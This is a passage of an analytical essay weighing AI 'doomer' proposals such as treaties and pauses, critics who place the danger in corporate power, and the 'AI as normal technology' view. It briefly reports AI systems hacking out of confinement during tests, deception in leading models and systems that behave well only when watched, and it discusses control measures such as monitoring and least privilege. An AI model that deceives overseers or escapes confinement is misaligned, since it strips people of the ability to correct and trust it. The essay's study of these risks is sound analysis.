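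Unlike other treaties, this one can't tolerate much cheating, because on the doomers' premises a single hidden project could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail, that governments do not yet have the will to sign it and that its monitoring could serve authoritarian ends. They think, however, that the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They propose building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency between governments. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and a consensus on methods that work, and strong controls on misuse were in place.

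They also see a downside to waiting. They thought the agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025. But once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, governments would also have to control how people run it, which is far more intrusive than controlling training. If Christiano is right about the coming year, such a system may be close.

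#### Krueger's moratorium

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the Statement on AI Risk but now wants much more than its signatories agreed to. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that calls for an "immediate indefinite international moratorium" on AI development. He makes the same demand as MIRI but doesn't need all four premises to reach it, because he also warns about military AI and about workers gradually losing their power.

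In October 2026 Krueger and researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere published a study of how to make a pause hold. They concluded that a worldwide pause in training the most advanced models is feasible if it is "hardwired", meaning that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and replace them with chips that can only run existing models. MIRI's draft leaves training chips in place under inspection, so a country could expel the inspectors and quickly start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments shut down existing chips and the factories that make them, but they chose the milder plan so that people could keep using the AI they already have. Krueger's group tries to get most of that delay while keeping existing models running.

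## The case that the danger lies in who owns and governs AI

A worldwide halt would need governments that are willing to enforce the law against some of the richest companies on Earth. Matt Stoller, an American writer who campaigns against monopolies, doubts that the US government will enforce even the laws it already has. Until it does, he thinks, new laws won't make AI safe either. Other governance-focused critics agree with him about the companies, though not always about the technology. None of them sets out the whole argument in steps, but put together it goes roughly like this:

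1. What AI does to people depends mostly on who deploys it and for what purpose.
2. A few companies and governments make those decisions.
3. The regulators, courts and boards that ought to restrain them are too weak, or the companies steer them (economists call this regulatory capture).
4. So the way to make AI safer is to restrain the powerful.

When The Lever, an investigative news outlet, republished an essay by Stoller in September 2026, its editor summed up this view in a note above the essay, writing that the real crisis "doesn't lie within the technology" and comes from society's failure to govern the people who build AI and profit from it. Stoller (2026) is more careful in the essay, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He accuses executives of engineering a panic and calls the doomers weird, but also accepts that AI is becoming more capable and that some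 dangerous things have happened.

### Who decides what AI is for

Many of the harms critics describe do not require superintelligence. According to *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026), the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. Israeli officers have testified that they felt absolved of killing civilians because the machine had made the choice. The insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims. Grossman thinks such problems often arise because people overrate AI, whereas doomers worry that people underrate it.

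These are partly examples of AI failing to work as intended, and a more accurate targeting system might have spared the school. The insurance case is better evidence for the critics because, if the allegation is true, the company profited from the errors and had little reason to want a more accurate model. The journalist Karl Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that AI is far more likely to kill your grandmother through badly automated refusals of medical cover than to hunt humanity to extinction.

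*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan, gives an example of software that does exactly what its owner wants. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes Amazon warehouses in which handheld devices calculate each worker's route, monitor bathroom breaks and automatically fire people who fall behind. He compares this to the factory methods of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who broke work into small timed motions, except that software now does the timing. Perfectly aligning the software would not improve the workers' treatment, because it would still serve Amazon's aims.

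Even a company's own board may be unable to make it use AI differently. O'Sullivan recalls that in November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman came back and board members resigned.

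This is probably the strongest evidence in the essay, because OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge so that investors would not have final control. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was never about saving humanity, only about profit. That goes too far, because people can sincerely want to save humanity and still give way when their jobs and shares are at stake, which ought to worry doomers as much as critics.

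### Regulators that don't regulate

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks Americans can no longer rely on the state to restrain a company when its board can't. He considers the fact that "public interest regulators no longer function" a much deadlier problem than any software.

Stoller gives details in another essay, which *Big Tech & AI* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes at length. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, announced that the Justice Department would lean strongly against taking AI companies to court. Stoller also cites documents from the *New York Times*'s copyright case. By his account, OpenAI admitted getting round paywalls to copy articles, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the news with "ah nice." A Microsoft director called the training of large models on copyrighted work the "largest theft of labor in human history." Stoller thinks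 the copying may have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Prosecutors once charged the programmer Aaron Swartz for downloading academic articles from the JSTOR archive, and Stoller sees no reason they couldn't charge OpenAI too.

It isn't settled whether the companies broke the law, though. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 lawsuits in the United States over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them, so he is not neutral. In one case the US government has filed a statement supporting the view that such training is "fair use", which copyright law permits. That fits Stoller's view that the government is on the companies' side, but the government could also be right about the law. Getting round a paywall is a separate issue and looks harder to defend.

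Companies can also shape rules in their own favour, as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders warned in their 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. They divided the people arguing about AI into doomsayers, reformers who care about harms already happening, and "warriors" who talk about national security. Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were then asking for rules against criminals and terrorists. Schneier and Sanders pointed out that such rules would be expensive to follow and so would probably protect large companies from start-ups. In Europe, meanwhile, the big American companies lobbied to exempt their general-purpose AI from the tightest rules.

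Most of this evidence is American, and the part about prosecutions concerns a single administration. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. The critics have shown that enforcement is weak in the United States, which matters a great deal because the leading Western companies are there. But they haven't shown that regulators everywhere have stopped working.

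Their complaint is also a problem for doomers. Stoller thinks the elite consensus that rules don't apply to the powerful will block future regulation as it blocks existing regulation. A government that won't prosecute a company for copying newspapers may also be unwilling to shut down the company's data centres. A doomer could answer that states treat weapons differently from copyright, and that a government that is lenient with its banks still guards its plutonium. This would apply to AI only if officials already believed it was more like plutonium than like banking.

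### Denying superintelligence and setting it aside

Some critics think the doomers are wrong about the technology. Bode calls extinction by software a completely unsubstantiated claim and sees no evidence that programs are about to gain full human awareness and kill everyone. The point about awareness doesn't answer MIRI's argument, which requires a system to be as persistent as the chess engine Stockfish but doesn't require it to be aware.

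In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) also denies that AI will wipe out humanity, but he thinks the fear that it will may help the movement against big technology companies. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer, a fellow at the antimonopoly Open Markets Institute, sees the threat in a huge speculative bubble and complains that even politicians who criticise AI accept that it will transform the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case that AI will remain a normal technology.

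Other critics don't deny that superintelligence is possible. O'Sullivan says none of his proposals depends on whether it arrives. Grossman thinks existential risk "deserves some attention". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to letting AGI dominate the debate while existing models urgently need governance.

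A few of these critics accept much of what doomers say. Butterick predicted in 2024 that failed alignment was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malignant AI, and he thinks events are starting to prove him right. He finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of confinement, since some already have. But he objects to science-fiction storytelling, which he thinks frightens people without pointing to any realistic policy. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers both to fear the technology and to regulate it aggressively.

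Nearly all of the four-step argument holds even if superintelligence is coming. Suppose that someone will build it in five years. In the meantime, Amazon will still fire people through handheld devices, Microsoft's money will still have more influence than a nonprofit board, and the Justice Department will be no more willing to prosecute. It still follows that society should restrain the powerful, so critics gain little by basing their case on a prediction about what software will never do.

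It doesn't follow that ownership is the *main* danger, because that claim requires comparing it with the risk of misalignment. Someone who puts a 30% chance on a misaligned superintelligence killing everyone could accept all four steps and still worry more about misalignment. A critic who wants to rank ownership first therefore needs a reason to think either that the misalignment risk is small or that the same remedies would deal with both.

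Müller and Spielkamp distrust this sort of comparison. If you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, they argue, the result outweighs every concern about people alive today. The 1% is also somebody's judgement about an unprecedented event rather than a measured frequency. They also hold that gains elsewhere can't make up for violating someone's basic rights. These are good objections to arguments that rely on vast numbers of future people, but most doomers' arguments don't. Killing the eight billion people alive today would be an extreme violation of their rights, and a 10% estimate from the people building the technology is alarming even if it is only a guess.

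### Technological determinism

Many of these critics reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society can only adapt to the results. O'Sullivan sees this idea in the way executives talk about AGI as if it were weather. He thinks such talk hides the decisions and investments that make one future more likely than another, and discourages people from asking whether anyone should build AGI at all. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, similarly complains that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei describe an existential threat as though they were passive witnesses and somebody else ought to prevent it.

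O'Sullivan adds that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. He thinks the date is convenient because it is close enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to put off accountability. This history is a reason for caution about forecasts, but people also predicted flying machines for centuries before anyone built one, and AI has improved a lot since he wrote. He also thinks the prediction is self-fulfilling, because companies pursuing AGI draw money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. If he is right about that, doomers have more reason to worry, because the investment makes human-level AI more likely.

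The charge of determinism fits a chief executive who says that AGI is coming whether we like it or not, but it fits pessimists less well. Müller and Spielkamp apply it to them too, citing a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the article's headline includes the words "Shut it All Down", which suggests he doesn't think the technology is inevitable. MIRI is deterministic only about what happens after people build superintelligence, when it thinks the builders' politics will no longer matter.

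Could a technology be like that? Langdon Winner, whose tomato harvester illustrated how a working machine can do harm, thought that some technologies come close. As Butterick explains, Winner wrote "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) against the common idea that technologies are neutral tools which people use well or badly. He argued that some technologies are political because their designers meant them to be. Others are political by nature, and here he separated a strong version from a weak one:

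- A technology may *require* a particular political arrangement. Winner's example is the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that its owners have to put it under a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command.
- A technology may only be *strongly compatible* with an arrangement and tend to bring it about. The harvester favoured growers with plenty of capital, but nothing about tomatoes made the small farms' ruin unavoidable.

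Critics sometimes cite Winner as an ally, and he does share their opposition to determinism, insisting that people make choices about technology. But he would reject the first step of their argument in its crudest form, that AI is a neutral instrument and only its owner matters. Much also depends on whether AI is more like the harvester or the bomb. If it is like the harvester, spreading ownership more widely can change who gains and who loses, but if it is like the bomb, a community cooperative would be no more suitable as its owner than as the owner of a warhead. MIRI's draft treaty, which would require chips to be registered and restrict research, fits the view that AI is like the bomb.

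Butterick thinks AI resembles the harvester, but on the scale of a whole country. He argues that liberal democracy depends on ordinary people having economic value, because citizens who lose their economic relevance soon lose their political relevance too. In his view, AI companies mainly sell the replacement of labour. If they succeed, capital becomes more concentrated and democracy gradually corrodes, even if no AI malfunctions and nobody uses it maliciously. The state would also run short of money. In 2023 the US government got 84% of its revenue from income and other payroll taxes, which would shrink just as mass unemployment drove up its costs.

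This partly explains how obedient AI could do far more harm than any harvester did. But the argument assumes AI that can do most people's jobs, so critics who deny that AI is very capable can't easily use it. Butterick himself thought the results so far were "middling". He answers that a machine can replace a worker without matching one, because it only has to fit an executive's idea of the work. When one technology company laid off 40% of its staff in early 2026 and credited AI, its shares rose by nearly 25%, which shows that investors liked the idea. But tools that don't work seem unlikely to produce lasting mass unemployment, since companies that kept their staff would outcompete those that didn't.

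### What the critics would do

Stoller first demands that governments enforce the laws they have. He wouldn't oppose new rules or agencies, but he thinks they miss the point while prosecutors leave powerful companies alone. He admits that putting Altman on trial sounds even less realistic than robots destroying the world. He has little faith in federal enforcement, so he looks to the individual states and to private rights of action, which let injured people sue without waiting for a prosecutor.

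Liability means making companies pay for the harm their products cause. Schneier and Sanders want legal standards for what AI systems do, and mandatory transparency during their development. Ideally, liability prevents harm, because an insurer that expects to lose expensive lawsuits over wrongly refused claims has a reason to test its AI model before using it. But liability requires a victim who survives to sue and a company rich enough to pay, and a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, even if it might kill a million people. Liability therefore suits harms from insurance decisions and chatbots much better than it suits extinction.

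Antitrust law restrains monopolies and blocks mergers that would reduce competition. A regulator could use it to stop a cloud provider from acquiring so much influence over an AI developer that it can decide who runs it, as Microsoft in effect did at OpenAI. Stoller calls the owners of the largest data centres illegal monopolists, but he also describes AI companies as competing fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese models. Both can be true, because renting out computers and selling models are different markets. Antitrust is less useful against problems caused by competition itself, such as the race Jacob Coxon complained about.

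Schneier and Sanders would add an AI "public option", by analogy with public health insurance. A publicly directed project would develop AI alongside private companies, giving people an alternative and keeping the companies in check. O'Sullivan suggests putting important computing resources under public or cooperative ownership.

O'Sullivan also wants the people affected by AI to have more say over it. Unions have already negotiated contract clauses on algorithmic management, sought the right to audit workplace systems and begun to build data trusts, through which workers control how others use information about them. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand treat data as a collective resource that outsiders may use only with the community's consent. Citizens' assemblies could decide whether a city uses facial recognition. He argues that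 voters can judge predictive policing without understanding how a neural network learns, just as they debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines.

AlgorithmWatch takes a more procedural approach. It develops Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments, which are systematic checks of whose rights a system might violate, and it tests existing products. When it examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, it found that the safeguards did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates. Such a fault is undramatic, but a company can fix it once somebody has found it.

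### Could accountable owners control a superintelligence?

A doomer could support every policy described so far and still expect everyone to die. A worker-owned cooperative would be no better than OpenAI at checking what goals its system had learned. A public option that tried to match the private companies would be one more entrant in the race. Butterick recounts what Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive at our discretion, regardless of which gorilla is in charge.

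One reply is that people have dealt with inhuman powers before, in the form of corporations. Schneier and Sanders quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks fear of AI is really fear of uncontrolled capitalism. He reads the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes the Earth to make paperclips, as a caricature of every start-up's business plan. Schneier and Sanders conclude that we should strengthen the rules known to limit corporate power. The comparison describes companies well but is less reassuring about AI. A corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison, and the law relies on all three. Those checks would not restrain a superintelligence that no longer needed people to act for it.

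Schneier and Sanders also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to appear gradually and leave time to change course. He may be right that there will be warnings, but warnings help only if somebody acts on them, and critics such as Bode argue that American regulators don't act.

The critics' better answer is that accountable institutions wouldn't build a superintelligence. Winner's first question about any technology was whether to pursue it at all, and he warned that people have the most freedom to choose before investment and habit have fixed the choice. O'Sullivan suggests that governments could require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous areas of AI research. If nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe, these rules amount to something close to MIRI's ban. Critics can also point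 out that a superintelligence, unlike an asteroid strike, will come about only if particular people decide to build it, so the danger depends on who controls those people.

This answer is good, but it supports only part of the original claim. Doomers already accept that governance is the place to act and that the builders are responsible, and the answer doesn't show that the machine would be safe in good hands. The rules would work by preventing anyone from having it, and people would want rules that strict only if they thought the technology itself might be lethal.

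A rule that requires a safety test before deployment may take effect too late, because a model can do damage while its developers are still testing it, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. For a superintelligence, the rule would have to apply before training. Regulators would also need to decide what counts as demonstrating safety when a system may behave well only because it knows that someone is watching. These questions of timing and evidence have little to do with ownership, and an honest regulator would need a lot of technical help with both.

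Doomers also need the critics' account of how institutions fail. Müller and Spielkamp describe a path to disaster in which human rights violations erode democracy until states can no longer cooperate to deal with existential threats. They admit that the idea needs more empirical research, but if it is even roughly right, a doomer who wants a treaty should care whether courts and regulators still work. Critics who leave the question of superintelligence open could join such a doomer in asking for strict limits. Bode would find that harder, because a regulator who shared his view of software would see nothing in it to stop.

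## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Bode would leave software alone because he doesn't think it can do very much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to do a great deal and still see no need to halt it. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed almost everything, but over decades, and people stayed in charge throughout.

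Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" partly to describe today's AI, partly to predict its future and partly to recommend how to treat it. They think people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They worry far more about case B, in which AI does what its operators want and institutions stay as they are, than about the other imagined case.

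In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They explain that the essay makes two arguments, one about how fast AI will change the economy and one about safety. The two are separate enough that a reader can accept one and reject the other.

### Four stages from a discovery to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from the theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each stage:

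1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies build a product on it, such as a code editor with AI inside.
3. Early adoption: individuals start making simple apps for themselves.
4. Adaptation: habits, organisations and laws change to fit. His example is extreme personalisation.

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and then hired and trained workers differently, so a better dynamo would not have helped much.

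Products can also be slow to develop, even when the method behind them is good. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because developers can't let a car learn from a million real crashes. Hospitals had a different problem with a sepsis prediction tool sold by the software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases on the wards. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors already treating the sepsis.

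Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, rather than when researchers develop it. Society therefore has many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects, and the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than most people think. They apply the same argument to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what a system can do lie outside it, in courts, clinical trials and company procedures, and it can't remove those by rewriting its own code.

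The argument works better for benefits than for harms, because a hospital has to adopt a tool before it can help anyone, while a criminal can use one without institutional approval. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and say that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. The break-ins of summer 2026 are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they happened during tests. A test with a live internet connection could be called a deployment, but then deployment, and any rule about it, would begin inside the laboratory.

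The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from their best-known opponents, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that the pair studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. They write that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but that one study found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly with little involvement from their institutions. They cite another study which found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

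Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that such figures lump trivial uses together with serious ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. These numbers are now old, but they show that counts of AI users can greatly overstate how many people rely on it.

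Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger argument about the typical hospital or law firm. That matters less than it might, because the scenario Alexander and his colleagues describe depends on only three adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company that wants to automate its own research doesn't have to rebuild a factory or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave the military, one of the three, out of their analysis because military AI involves classified capabilities and needs a study of its own.

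Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that the speed limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so they argue that the two decades self-driving cars needed must reflect how much data today's AI requires, and they see no reason why future systems couldn't manage with less. A reader who had taught motorcycle riding objected under the post that learners seem to have much of the skill already. They push the handlebars the "wrong" way to turn right, without being taught to or noticing that they do. If evolution supplied part of the skill, the teenager is a poor guide to what a machine could learn from the same practice. That weakens the example but doesn't show that the limit is fixed, since nobody has shown that AI's need for data can't fall. Limits that have nothing to do with data look firmer. For example, if a drug's side effects take three years to appear, nobody can observe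 them sooner.

### Keeping control without alignment

Doomers generally assume that very capable AI will end up very powerful, so they ask how to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think an AI should be compared with a team of people using AI. They doubt that a machine on its own will far outperform such a team, except in a few activities like chess, where speed decides the result. They make two testable predictions: that AI will not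 do meaningfully better than trained humans with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

If they are right, controlling AI is an extension of ordinary safety engineering, which already has plenty of methods:

- Under the principle of least privilege, operators give a system access only to what its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a set threshold.
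- Monitoring alerts a person when its behaviour departs from what operators expect.
- Designers can make its actions reversible.
- A simpler and more reliable AI can watch a more capable one.

None of these controls requires the system to have good aims. A bank that counts its tills every evening doesn't have to be certain that every cashier is honest. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving them without reading them.

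They also think alignment would do little against misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The request looks the same as one from a marketing department, and the evidence of fraud is only in the fraudster's own software, which the model never sees. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

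But companies have to want to keep AI under control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect market incentives to provide most of the motivation, with regulation filling the gaps. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and leads the field, Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give social media as a case where this failed. Companies neglected safety for years and regulators were slow, partly because it is so hard to trace a social harm back to a recommendation algorithm. It is much easier to tell whose car hit a pedestrian. If an AI system hid its misbehaviour, the harm would also be hard to trace, so the market might punish the company late or never.

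Alexander and his colleagues accept control as a stopgap while AI is roughly as capable as people. For more capable AI, they borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, which says that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case you will die whatever you do. They compare Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to using https, the standard encryption for web pages, and their own to making sure that Mossad never wants to kill you. They add that intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still have to worry about whether their own staff are working for Russia.

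The Mossad joke shows that control has an upper limit, but real intelligence agencies don't rely on loyalty alone. They also apply the principle of least privilege by restricting what each employee can see. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody should let an AI become as powerful as Mossad. It is less clear whether anyone can prevent that, because an AI agent becomes more useful as its owner gives it more access.

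By November 2025 the two camps had moved considerably closer. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they jointly wrote that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They concluded that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They still disagree about what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can learn, act alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Alexander's colleagues expect other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, leaving alignment as the only protection.

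### An asteroid and a war

In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set unless somebody intervened, and the 2% reflected how imprecisely they had measured it. Further measurements settled the matter. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, watching more closely won't settle that, because it depends on decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet.

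Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more research could tell us. The risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative in this sense, while the risk of nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the paperclip maximiser to explain why the true risk might be zero. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that lacked common sense would fail at errands like this long before anyone let it run something important. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in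 leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". They say defenders can look inside the system, use other AI to detect deception and keep further safeguards outside the system.

The errand example is a good answer to the paperclip story but a poor answer to MIRI, which worries about systems that understand perfectly well what people want and therefore pass every test. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against MIRI depends entirely on the claim that deception is a manageable engineering problem. They give reasons to hope that it is, but they don't demonstrate it.

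Narayanan and Kapoor use the idea of speculative risk to argue against basing AI policy on cost-benefit analysis. A cost-benefit analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so an outcome with value U and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × U, and then picks the policy with the best total. This method needs probabilities based on past data or known rules. A car insurer has records of past accidents and a poker player can calculate from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the principle, from liberal political thought, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would rather fund research that reduces the uncertainty, and choose policies that help, or at least do no harm,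 whichever side turns out to be right.

Alexander and his colleagues don't think the category is coherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Someone with perfect foresight would give either event a probability of 0% or 100%. And some harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, also lack a precise model.

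Even if the category made sense, Alexander and his colleagues think it would be dangerous to set such risks aside. Governments that waited for proof about the new coronavirus in 2020 acted too late. On March 3 of that year, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and extrapolated. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, even if they couldn't say exactly what would stop the virus.

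This is slightly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want more research on AI risks and early warning systems and never advise assuming that the risk is zero. The distinction is also useful as a matter of degree, since research is worth more where it could settle the question. But a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid YR4 even though its 2% chance of impact came from imprecise measurement, and they could rely on further observation because it would give them the answer years before 2032. If an AI system behaves well until it can win, the decisive observation may come after it has won. The asteroid analogy assumes that warnings will arrive in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is sensible if they do.

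### What would show that AI is not normal

Most of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Alexander and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would begin within two to ten years and produce systems that would make every calculation about what AI "can't possibly do" moot. They were surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned it.

The two replied in their guide that Alexander mostly talks past them, because they disagree with him about what the cruxes are. They left out self-improvement because they don't think it leads to superintelligence. In their view, the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie in the outside world, and better technical design can't remove them. They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him too.

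Proponents of the normal-technology view have said what would count against it. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the joint text, they went further and agreed that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. These statements are hard to reconcile with a remark in the same guide that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views, since whether it should would depend on the breakthrough.

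Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid self-improvement more attention. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in July, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives, and said the prospect didn't worry him much. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts more than 50% on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil of Mechanize, one of the critics who called the doomers' story unfalsifiable, puts it at around 20%. Even if Erdil is right, there is a one in five chance that the world will soon come close to meeting the condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework fails.

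### Institutions that adapt badly

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is normal, its most important harms will be inequality, surveillance, worse working conditions, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They blame people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests. This fits O'Sullivan's view, but their main fear differs from his and Stoller's. They worry most that institutions will adapt badly, which can happen even if nobody intends harm. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from failing to modernise it has become obvious.

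This leads Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) to criticise people whom an opponent of corporate power would usually count as allies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL, they object to those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want to fit the technology around them. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They are equally critical of the belief that superintelligence will overcome all obstacles, which they find among chief executives and, to their surprise, some of the industry's fiercest critics.

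In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues agree with sceptics that clinical trials, which take years, will slow the cures for nearly every disease that enthusiasts expect from AI. But they also ask how to make trials faster. Stoller might reasonably ask who gains when reformers loosen rules that companies find inconvenient. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want rules that companies would not choose for themselves, including mandatory transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

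Those who see AI as a normal technology distrust concentrated power in the state as well as in companies. This separates them from doomers, whose plans need strong central control, and to some extent from critics who want a tougher government.

### Resilience

Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover, wherever the harm starts. In the 2026 essay they illustrate it with computer security. As the internet spread, worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and learning to test and patch their software more quickly, and governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

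Fuzzers are a closer precedent for AI. Programmers have for years used these tools to bombard software with unusual inputs and see what breaks, and they find flaws on a scale that no unaided human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems and could repair the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which add to these tools, should need a completely different response.

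Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful. For a while attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. AI may give attackers the advantage again, and the victims would probably be schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which can't defend themselves as technology companies can. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for all of these, and rewards for experts who find flaws in them. The precedent is encouraging, but it involves tools that do nothing until a person runs them, so it is weak evidence about an AI agent that attacks on its own initiative. Alexander and his colleagues add that defensive AI is no help if it is misaligned too.

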